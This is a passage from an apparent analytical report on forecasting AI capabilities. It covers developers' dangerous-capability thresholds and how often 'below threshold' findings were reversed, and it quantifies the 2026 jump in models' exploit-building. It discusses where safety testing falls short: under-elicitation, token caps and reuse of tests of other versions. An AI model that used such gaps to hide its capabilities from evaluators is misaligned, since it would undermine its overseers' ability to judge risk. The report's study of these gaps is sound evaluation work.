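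It is harder to say whether the forecasters overestimated uplift, the ratio between the two rates. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every ratio in the table. AI might have greatly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, and they calculate that the trial therefore had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

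To get a more precise estimate, they combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave a ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, but their implied ratio of 1.3 was closest to this estimate. Dividing one median by another only roughly shows what a group expected, but it suggests that the virologists overestimated novices in general more than they overestimated AI's effect.

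Other results pointed to a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. As with the 32-step hacking task discussed earlier, counting only completed tasks can hide partial progress.

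### Why test scores and practical help diverged

OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had matched a top team of virologists on a written test but did not noticeably help novices finish the laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues suggest that some of this difference comes from the people using the model. Experts write the questions in tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, so the model receives a precise, technical description of the problem. A novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones.

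Much laboratory skill is also hard to put into words, such as how to work without contaminating the cells and what healthy cells look like. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group became less confident that the models were helping them, while people in the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

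The participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. They had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have been useful. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed in the cell task, so heavier use alone would not obviously have helped.

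By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) presents evidence that people with limited biological training can perform at or above expert level on biology tasks done entirely on computers, with help from AI models. Laboratory work requires planning an experiment and answering questions about it, but the person still has to carry the experiment out.

The trial doesn't show that models are safe in this domain. It tested novices, and a trained biologist might benefit more because they could check a model's advice. The researchers also simplified some tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, so success in the trial would not prove that someone could complete the whole process alone. They warn against treating their result as a worst case, since later models, better tools and more practised users could increase the effect.

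This complicates the forecast about OpenAI's risk level. Epoch AI concluded that respondents who gave it a 30% chance had underestimated how much models could help novices, and that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met OpenAI's definition. The trial ended before GPT-5.2 existed. A company can also raise a risk level as a precaution, so OpenAI's change doesn't prove that novices could now make a weapon.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters' median estimate was 0.3% before they learned the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. They gave the first estimate months after o3 had matched the virologists, yet it was no higher than the earlier expert group's baseline of 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the two groups had different participants and answered slightly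 different questions, but it suggests that passing the test seemed less alarming after it happened than it had beforehand.

After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Half of the answers for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given that many of the forecasters had not seen those models. Nobody appears to have published such a repeat, so the forecasts remain unscored. They are also a new prior based on old models, and could prove as misleading as the one the trial overturned.

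### What a trend line would have predicted

Extending the current trend did at least as well as expert opinion in the 2022 tournament, but a trend can change. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, examined how much this matters by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

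score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α controls how steeply the score rises on each benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have been scored on several of the same benchmarks, a computer can estimate all the values together, including those for models that have no benchmark in common.

The researchers then took the trend in the best models' capability as of the start of September 2024 and extended it forward. The projection slightly underestimated capability over the next year, probably because developers had begun to use reasoning training. The researchers had deliberately chosen the worst starting date, just before the first reasoning models appeared, so the small error is encouraging for people who rely on trends.

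In a less reassuring analysis in the same paper, the researchers used a computer to estimate when the trend changed, and the result was April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards. A forecaster who kept using the old rate for a year after the change would have ended up 0.34 units too low, which is about six months of progress at the new rate.

Developers could watch for such changes, but with some delay and some false alarms. In simulations with realistic noise, the method took two to three months to detect that progress had doubled in speed. It also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

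A single scale averages over many skills, which was also a weakness of Anthropic's old measure of effective compute. Most of the benchmarks do not measure dangerous abilities, and a forecast can be nearly right about general capability but far off in a particular domain. The median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath but 20 points too low on Cybench.

### A continuing panel of experts

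The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the most regular source of new forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Because the panel answers new questions every month, it may eventually show whether experts correct their errors as evidence comes in.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panellists forecast how growing use of AI will affect AI research and development. The organisers chose the topic because some experts believe that AI systems that help build better AI could cause an explosion in capabilities.

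The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round, the first in which the organisers repeated an earlier question. That question, from the summer of 2025, was about AI's effect on society by 2040. Nobody can score the answers for many years, but comparing the two sets shows whether panellists have changed their minds. The same round asked how far METR's measure of time horizon would rise in the near term. Those answers can be scored much sooner, and an evaluator could use them to choose a doubling time for the expiry formula.

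Another round, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, dealt more directly with harm. Panellists estimated future financial losses from cybercrime and the chance that a major government would restrict the release of a model. The answers would help show whether people who underestimate test scores also underestimate harm, though the laboratory trial suggests that they may not.

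Some of the panel's questions have no outside event to settle them and depend on what the panellists later judge to have happened. The institute had to revise its first report on the panel after readers objected to how it presented the answers to one such question. Errors on these questions would be weak evidence about what models can do.

### How far these errors apply to evaluators

A developer's own evaluators have an advantage over outside forecasters because they know how a new model was trained and can test it. OpenAI's staff knew o3's mathematics score before the respondents to AI Digest's early December survey did, so the 30-point error in those responses is weak evidence of what an OpenAI evaluator would have predicted. Evaluators also need to forecast only the next release or two, while the virology forecasters had to look many years ahead.

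When evaluators skip a domain, though, they give up their most important advantage. They may know that the model has had more reasoning training, but they have no new score showing how that affected its hacking or biology skills. This puts them in much the same position as the survey respondents who started from 35% on Cybench when the true figure was 45%. They may even be worse off, because tournament forecasters are rewarded for accuracy, while an evaluator who finds a problem may delay the company's release.

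The forecasting studies can't show how often developers are wrong to skip a domain, because their organisers tended to choose questions about abilities that seemed likely to change, while developers skip domains where change seems unlikely. A high benchmark score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has crossed a developer's threshold, which usually concerns practical success. In biology, experts were much too slow to expect a high test score but much too quick to expect practical success.

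The studies are more useful for setting margins. In the 2025 survey of five benchmarks, the median forecast was within about 7 points of the result on the three that didn't test computer use or hacking (counting RE-Bench as close), but nearly 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. If an evaluator's yearly forecast for cyber tasks is no better than the survey's median, a 10-point gap between the expected score and the alert threshold would be too small. Five benchmarks in one year can't establish how large the gap should be, and a new kind of training could require a larger one.

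Developers could also collect better evidence of their own forecasting accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, with a record of each forecaster's accuracy. Evaluators could likewise record a probability of error whenever they skip a domain. If they gave a 5% chance of error to each of 40 skip judgments, about two should prove wrong. To check this, they would have to test at least a random sample of the skipped domains, because otherwise they would count only the errors they discovered by accident.

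The table gives the direction of each error. "Too low" means models were more capable or more useful than forecasters expected, or reached a given level sooner.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind forecasters on MATH and MMLU, 2021 | Scores well below the result | Far upper tail of the forecasts | Too low |
| Tournament superforecasters on four AI measures, 2022 | 9.7% average probability | All four happened | Too low |
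| Tournament domain experts on the same measures, 2022 | 24.6% average probability | All four happened | Too low |
| Matching a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Too low |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
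| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OpenAI raising its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear level to High | 30% probability | Happened, by Epoch AI's count | Too low |
| Trend line from September 2024 | Slower growth in capability | Slightly faster growth | Slightly too low |
| Novices with AI completing the core laboratory tasks, 2025 | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |

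## How often developers' "below threshold" findings were later reversed

Large developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their releases. Most cards state whether the company judged the model to be below its thresholds, so comparing cards shows how long each "below" finding lasted before the company did not repeat it for a later model.

In a sample of releases from August 2024 to July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic dropped about a fifth of their "below threshold" findings within six months and just over two-fifths within a year. The earlier models may really have been below the threshold, so these figures are not error rates.

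### The findings, model by model

Until April 2025, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four domains: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could release a model only if the rating was Medium or lower with safeguards in place. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rated that model borderline Medium for persuasion and Low in the other three domains.

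The o1 models, OpenAI's first with large-scale reasoning training, followed a few months later. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) rated o1 Medium for weapons and persuasion and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy, the same ratings it had given o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini.

o1's test results were much further from High in hacking than in biology. Given 12 attempts at each hacking exercise, o1 solved 46% at high-school level, 13% at college level and 13% at professional level. In biology, it was already close to experts on written tests. Scientists with doctorates compared its answers about biological threats with those of human experts and preferred the model's for accuracy 75% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, o1 beat the median expert's score of 57% but not the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI kept the rating at Medium because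 it believed the model could help experts plan but could not replace the hands-on skills that novices lack.

How far a model appeared to be from the threshold also depended on the test's format. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that o1-preview scored 75% on a published set of questions about faulty laboratory instructions, close to the human experts' 79%. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions of this kind so that models had to supply their own answers. Every model it tested on that version scored below the median expert's 42%.

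In January 2025, OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy, one level above o1, and left the weapons and cyber ratings unchanged. In April it adopted its second framework, which has only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* placed both models below High in all three domains the company still tracked.

OpenAI's first reversal came in the summer of 2025. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI warned in June that its models might soon reach High in biology, and in July it released ChatGPT agent at that level. In December it gave a similar warning about cyberattacks, and in February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in that domain.

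On 9 July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) kept the cyber rating at High. In early August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

Anthropic's policy used numbered safety levels and allowed the company to release a model under the second level only if the model was ["sufficiently far away"](#) from the thresholds for the third.

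Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on that basis in February 2025. In May it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level as a precaution, because it could no longer show that the model was far enough below the weapons threshold. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at the second level.

The clearest early sign that Google DeepMind might reverse a "below threshold" finding is that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level, and the model was still below the alert threshold for weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported these results in a comparison of the tests that eight developers ran on their 2025 models.

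The table gives the companies' own findings. A dash marks a domain that the count below does not use for that release.

| Model | Date | Weapons | Cyberattack | Autonomy or AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Low | Low | Low |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 2024 | Medium | Low | Low |
| o1 | December 2024 | Medium | Low | Low |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium |
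| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Below third-level threshold | No formal threshold | Below |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Third level not ruled out; below the next threshold | No formal threshold | Below |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Below alert threshold | Alert threshold passed; dangerous level not reached | Dangerous level not reached |
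| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | – | High | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Below the higher threshold | No formal threshold | Below, but harder to rule out |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| Astra | August to September 2026 | – | Critical not ruled out, then Critical | – |

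### How many findings the companies reversed

The count below is our own; neither company publishes one. A finding is a company's judgment that one model is below the next threshold in one domain, meaning the lowest threshold the company has not yet declared reached. For GPT-5 in biology, that threshold is Critical, because OpenAI had already declared High reached.

A finding counts as reversed when the company first announces that any of its models has reached the threshold, that it will treat a model as having reached it, or that it cannot rule out that a model has. The time to reversal runs from the release of the model originally found below the threshold to that announcement.

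The count covers the general-purpose models in the table. ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex are included only because their releases reversed earlier findings. DeepMind is excluded because its model passed only an alert threshold, and persuasion is excluded because OpenAI stopped rating it. OpenAI's biology and chemistry domain counts as a continuation of its old weapons domain, and AI self-improvement as a continuation of autonomy. The count ends on 1 September 2026, so it excludes releases added to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page since then, such as GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.1 Terra.

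"Unsettled" in the table means less than 12 months of evidence exists, or the company replaced the threshold within 12 months. The 12-month column includes the six-month reversals.

| Threshold | Findings | Reversed within 6 months | Reversed within 12 months | Reversed later | Held for 12 months or more | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology: High | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
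| OpenAI, cyber: High | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement: High | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| OpenAI, biology: Critical | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, cyber: Critical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, weapons: third level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, weapons: higher threshold | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic, entry-level AI research | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
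| **Total** | **27** | **5** | **9** | **4** | **8** | **6** |

Excluding unsettled findings, the companies reversed 9 of 21 (43%) within 12 months and 5 of 23 (22%) within six months. The six-month total includes two more findings because they had lasted six months but remain unsettled at 12 months.

Two reversals fall within a week of the six-month or 12-month limit. GPT-5's cyber finding lasted two days less than six months, and o3-mini's lasted five days more than 12 months. Moving both limits by a week could change the totals to 4 and 10.

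Reversal rates differed widely by domain. OpenAI eventually reversed all 11 of its "below High" findings in biology and cyberattack, seven of them within a year, but none in AI self-improvement. A developer who applied the overall 43% rate to every domain would trust old findings too much in biology and cyberattack and too little in AI self-improvement.

The reversal rate also depends on the framework. Of the nine findings OpenAI made under its second framework, it reversed four within a year, two lasted at least a year, and three are unsettled. Four of the six settled findings were therefore reversed, compared with eight of 18 when the older framework is included.

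### Low ratings lasted longer than Medium ones

OpenAI's older ratings give some support for testing domains less often when models are far from the threshold. In biology and cyberattack, no Low rating was followed by High in less than 11 months. GPT-4o's Low rating for weapons lasted 11 months, and the four Low ratings for cyberattack lasted between 12 and 18 months. The three Medium ratings for weapons lasted 10, 7 and 5.5 months.

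Judging by OpenAI's later findings, a developer who skipped one round of cyber tests soon after a Low rating would therefore not have missed a High model. This suggests that OpenAI was right to place its Low-rated models some distance below High. The evidence is limited, however, because all five Low ratings ended with just two announcements, and the pace of progress may have changed since.

The newer framework gives readers less of this information, because "Below High" can describe a model far from the threshold or one just short of it. According to Axios, GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Both came before the first model that OpenAI treated as High, so they had the same official status despite the 49-point difference. An evaluator who reuses the label without the score loses the best available evidence about how long the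 label will last.

The one below-threshold finding about the Critical cyber threshold lasted 29 days, from the GPT-5.6 card in July to the August announcement about Astra. OpenAI had a new model to test and noticed the change quickly. If it had carried the July finding forward for six months, it would have had no reason to treat Astra differently from its predecessor.

### A weak test with room to spare

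In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed the elicitation gaps in its early tests and wrote that it believed "the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low". A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team who had helped revise the policy gave a different account in an online discussion, writing that "there was significant under-elicitation but the distance to the thresholds was large enough" to make crossing them unlikely even with better elicitation.

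In the earlier formula, *u* is the amount that better testing would have added. The company's public wording suggests that *u* was small, while the employee says it was large but still smaller than the gap to the threshold. Both accounts support the same decision about the model of the time, but if *u* covered much of the gap, later models needed less improvement to reach the threshold than the old scores implied.

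In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that tests still showed the company's models to be "sufficiently far from the thresholds". Seven months later, in May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make that claim about Opus 4 for weapons. That gap was only one month longer than the six-month interval between full assessments that the company adopted in the October revision.

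Anthropic's models stayed clearly below the threshold for longer in AI research. Anthropic first reported difficulty ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automating entry-level research when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 13 months after the October 2024 announcement. In February 2026, it still placed Opus 4.6 below the threshold.

None of this shows that the October judgment was wrong when Anthropic made it. The company did not publish an estimate of how much capability its weak elicitation had missed, so outsiders cannot calculate how much a better test would have shortened the seven-month gap. Opus 4 was also a new model, and Anthropic never established that it had crossed the weapons threshold.

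### Releases that relied on tests of another version

Developers sometimes test a release more lightly because they consider it a small change. OpenAI did this with o1. It ran its dangerous-capability tests on a near-final version, then continued post-training to improve instruction following and answer formatting. OpenAI decided that the earlier results still applied to the final version because the changes were incremental and the base model was the same.

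The released version of o1 may have been better at hacking than the one OpenAI tested, which complicates that decision. According to the card, the tested version scored 13% on college-level hacking exercises, while o1-preview had scored 25%. OpenAI attributed most of the gap to o1-preview's better instruction-following, a general skill that OpenAI then improved in o1 before release.

The Low rating would probably have survived a new test, since OpenAI had also rated o1-preview Low despite its higher score. Later findings did not contradict the rating either. The next model in the table with a published rating, o3-mini, was also Low. The decision seems to have been safe because the score was far from the threshold. If the score had been close, a change that OpenAI itself linked to hacking performance would have been a poor reason to reuse the old result.

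METR's test of o1 shows how much a modest change in set-up could affect a model's performance. With a simple scaffold, o1 did worse on METR's tasks than the best publicly available model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, partly by adding a step that chose among six options for each action. o1 then did better than Claude had with the simple scaffold, and about as well as people given two hours per task.

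A model's smaller size does not always justify lighter testing. OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy less than two months after rating the full o1 Low. If OpenAI had assumed that a "mini" model must be less capable than the last full one, it would have reused a rating that was too low. Medium was still below the level that would have blocked release.

Later practice was more careful in some respects. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI ran its final safety tests of GPT-5 on the version it released, and that Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In July 2026, OpenAI treated the two cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, as High in both biology and cyberattack, like the flagship, Sol.

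OpenAI has also reported on some smaller releases by adding to an existing system card instead of writing a new one. It added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) within three weeks, and another a week later on "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra. With an appendix, it is more important to check which results are new and which come from the original model, though the format does not necessarily mean less testing.

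### Findings that have held

Around the start of 2025, researcher Buck Shlegeris told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". An inability argument is a case for releasing a model on the grounds that it cannot do a particular dangerous thing. Within about a year, both companies had stopped relying on that argument alone for weapons, and OpenAI had also stopped for cyberattacks. But the prediction was too broad, because some findings of inability held for much longer.

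In July 2026, OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 below High in AI self-improvement, as it had rated o3 15 months earlier. The earlier autonomy ratings go back to August 2024. This is the longest unbroken series of below-threshold findings in the count, and some experts expect progress in this domain to be the fastest once it begins.

Anthropic's log of policy changes also records no crossing of its higher weapons threshold up to late May 2026. The company introduced this threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons, and judged Opus 4 to be below it two months later. By late May 2026, the threshold concerned the production of novel chemical or biological weapons. By Anthropic's account, anyone who expected models to move quickly from helping novices with known weapons to helping experts with new ones has so far been wrong.

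The finding on AI research is harder to classify. Anthropic never declared that a model could automate an entry-level researcher's work, but in February 2026 it replaced that threshold with one based on doubling the pace of AI progress. The November 2026 announcement to investors that Zinner reported came after the count ended. It would reverse the company's position, but because it rested on expected future models, it would not show that any existing model had produced a sustained doubling.

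That a "below threshold" finding has held means only that the company has not changed it. Outside reviewers may still have doubts, as METR did about Anthropic's finding on automated research for its mid-July models.

### Why these figures are not an error rate

Calculating an error rate requires knowing which models were above a threshold when the developer judged them to be below it. A reversal usually concerns a later model. For example, OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High doesn't show that GPT-5 was High six months earlier. Of the nine findings reversed within a year, anywhere from none to all nine could have been wrong when the companies made them. Some of the findings that weren't reversed could also be wrong.

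The nine reversals also come from only four changes of position: Anthropic's on weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI's on biology in July 2025, on High cyber capability in February 2026, and on Critical cyber capability in August 2026. A company that released twice as many models before each change would have more findings to reverse, even if its models had improved at the same rate. Starting the count a year earlier would also lower the percentage, because it would add more findings that lasted longer than 12 months.

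The reversals are uncertain because developers made them as a precaution. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and OpenAI chose to "treat" later models as High in biology and cyberattack. Astra is the only one that OpenAI went on to say met the threshold. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning and evaluating as though every new model might reach High in cyberattack, which made it more likely to apply the label before it had proof. The laboratory trial of novices also leaves open the possibility that the 2025 declarations in biology came too early.

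The thresholds also changed during the same period. Anthropic replaced its AI research threshold, then clarified the new definition in April 2026 because readers could have taken "doubling" to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity instead of the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In May it revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A model could therefore cross one version of a threshold but not another without any change in its abilities.

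An older dispute shows that even identifying the threshold can be hard. Anthropic's 2023 policy associated early signs of autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help) with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks. A later evaluation report described 50% on five such tasks as a warning line below the real threshold. Critics accused the company of weakening its rule, but some reread the policy and accepted that its wording was ambiguous and that it had presented the tasks as placeholders. The 2024 revision replaced this threshold with one based on AI research, so waiting for a model to pass the old one won't settle the dispute.

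Developers also judge their own models. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that OpenAI's framework lets its chief executive decide whether evaluations happen, who carries them out and what resources they receive. It also argues that the framework requests, but does not require, that the board's safety committee hold the chief executive to account for bypassing evaluations. A low reversal count could therefore reflect either accurate tests or reluctance to change a rating, although the existence of these powers doesn't show that anyone has used them to avoid an unwelcome result.

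Finally, the count leaves out decisions to skip a domain entirely. It includes only findings from domains that developers considered important enough to assess, and these may be the domains where capabilities were most likely to change. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, three of the eight developers reported no cyber tests for the models it examined, and five reported none for autonomous AI research, so those developers had no "below threshold" findings in those domains that could later be reversed.

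## The 2026 jump in cyber capability

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could almost never turn a software flaw into a working attack. In April, it reported that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so in most of its attempts on nearly the same test. The March result was accurate, but within weeks it no longer described Anthropic's best model. This is the best-documented case of a recent result becoming outdated, because Anthropic and several outside groups were testing cyber capability closely at the time.

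### From 2 exploits to 181

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Finding vulnerabilities helps defenders fix them, while building exploits is closer to doing harm.

Early in 2026, Anthropic worked with Mozilla to see how many vulnerabilities Opus 4.6 could find in Mozilla's browser, Firefox. The model found 22 in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. Anthropic then asked the model to build exploits for the flaws it had reported. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", which gave defenders the advantage, but warned that the gap was unlikely to last very long.

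On 7 April, Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the new model had built working exploits 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the number of attempts as 250, so the model built a working exploit in 72% of them.

Even if Opus 4.6 made only 250 attempts, two successes would put its true success rate below about 3%, so bad luck does not explain the old score. Both models also had much the same task. Nearly all of the difference therefore looks like *c*, the gain since the old test, and very little like *u*, the amount that better testing would have added.

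Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two from the test, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Overall, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and did so unreliably. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after the removal. Anthropic guesses that it had been identifying the two most promising flaws, failing to exploit them, and not using others that it could have. A low score can therefore depend partly on which tasks the testers include.

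Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these abilities, and that the abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but it fits OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss, in which specialised hacking practice helped little because the model's general weaknesses held it back. If the claim is right, a developer whose training plan contains no hacking could still see a jump in hacking ability.

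Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, before the March post appeared. The post described only Opus 4.6, and its writers may not yet have known how well the new model could build exploits. But anyone who relied on the post to judge what Anthropic's models could do was probably already out of date.

### How the choice of test changed the size of the jump

Anthropic ran both models on several other cyber tests, and the gains varied enormously.

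One test was CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model reproduces known vulnerabilities from a short description. In another, Anthropic ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects, from roughly 7,000 starting points, and graded the worst crash they caused on a five-level scale, from an ordinary crash to complete control of the program.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a third test, ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 vulnerabilities. A group of universities and research institutes developed the benchmark with contributions from AI companies, including Anthropic. Models had two hours to build an exploit for each vulnerability.

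| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known vulnerabilities (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Open-source projects, two mildest levels of crash | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Open-source projects, complete control | 0 | 10 |
| Building exploits (ExploitGym) | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| Building exploits for Firefox | 2 in several hundred | 181 of 250 |

The score rose by about a quarter on CyberGym, roughly doubled for mild crashes, and rose tenfold on ExploitGym. On the Firefox test, it rose about ninetyfold if the two models made similar numbers of attempts. If ExploitGym's successes include those achieved through a flaw other than the intended one, the counts become 36 and 226, and the gain falls to about sixfold.

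Part of the explanation is that models already near the top of a benchmark can't improve much on it. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the exercises Anthropic gave it from Cybench, the hacking benchmark in the 2025 forecasting survey. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about its best models. Opus 4.6 had almost no complete successes on the Firefox test, which left Mythos Preview far more room to improve.

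The CyberGym result is mildly encouraging about light tests. Its 16-point rise would have been enough to stop a developer from reusing the old model's cyber result under the European "similarly safe or safer" clause. But the rise greatly understated how much the ability to build exploits had grown, so a developer who used its size to decide how urgently to act would have been badly misled.

### A trend line that fell behind

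The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

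The February estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and most of that period had already passed when AISI made the slower estimate. The first two figures therefore don't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter. A developer who used the 8-month figure to set expiry dates in November would probably have assumed too slow a rate from the start.

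Sonnet 4.5 resembles the hypothetical model with a 15-minute horizon, which would need 23.5 months to reach 8 hours at the faster rate. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. By May 2026, AISI had reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all of AISI's six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Six tasks are too few to measure Mythos Preview's horizon precisely, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacking model at the time. Even so, a forecast of 23.5 months would have been too long by more than a year.

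AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so it cannot tell how far beyond that the newest models could go. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and it has few human timings for the six longest. It also fitted the curve to a small number of models, although the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out. METR's separate measurements of software tasks imply a similar rate, a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024.

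Later evidence is mixed. Anthropic reported in June that its next model of this class, Mythos 5, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at skills such as building exploits, so another jump of the same size did not follow immediately. But by September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyber capability.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into a single index to roughly estimate the size of the jump. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

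This helps in choosing *j*, the number of doublings that the expiry formula reserves for a sudden jump. At AISI's February rate, seven months of ordinary progress equals about 1.5 doublings, and 13 months equals about 2.8. The three doublings reserved in the earlier example would therefore have just covered the top of Epoch AI's range. The conversion is rough because the index and the time horizon measure different things, but a developer who had reserved only one doubling would probably have reserved too few.

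### Token limits

When AISI calculates time horizons, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their horizons. The limit also keeps old and new results comparable.

Capped scores understate what models can do, and the gap grows over time because recent models gain more from a larger budget than older ones did. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. A capped score is therefore useful for following a trend but a poor estimate of what a well-funded attacker could achieve. In the earlier notation, *u* grows with each new model even though the testing method stays the same.

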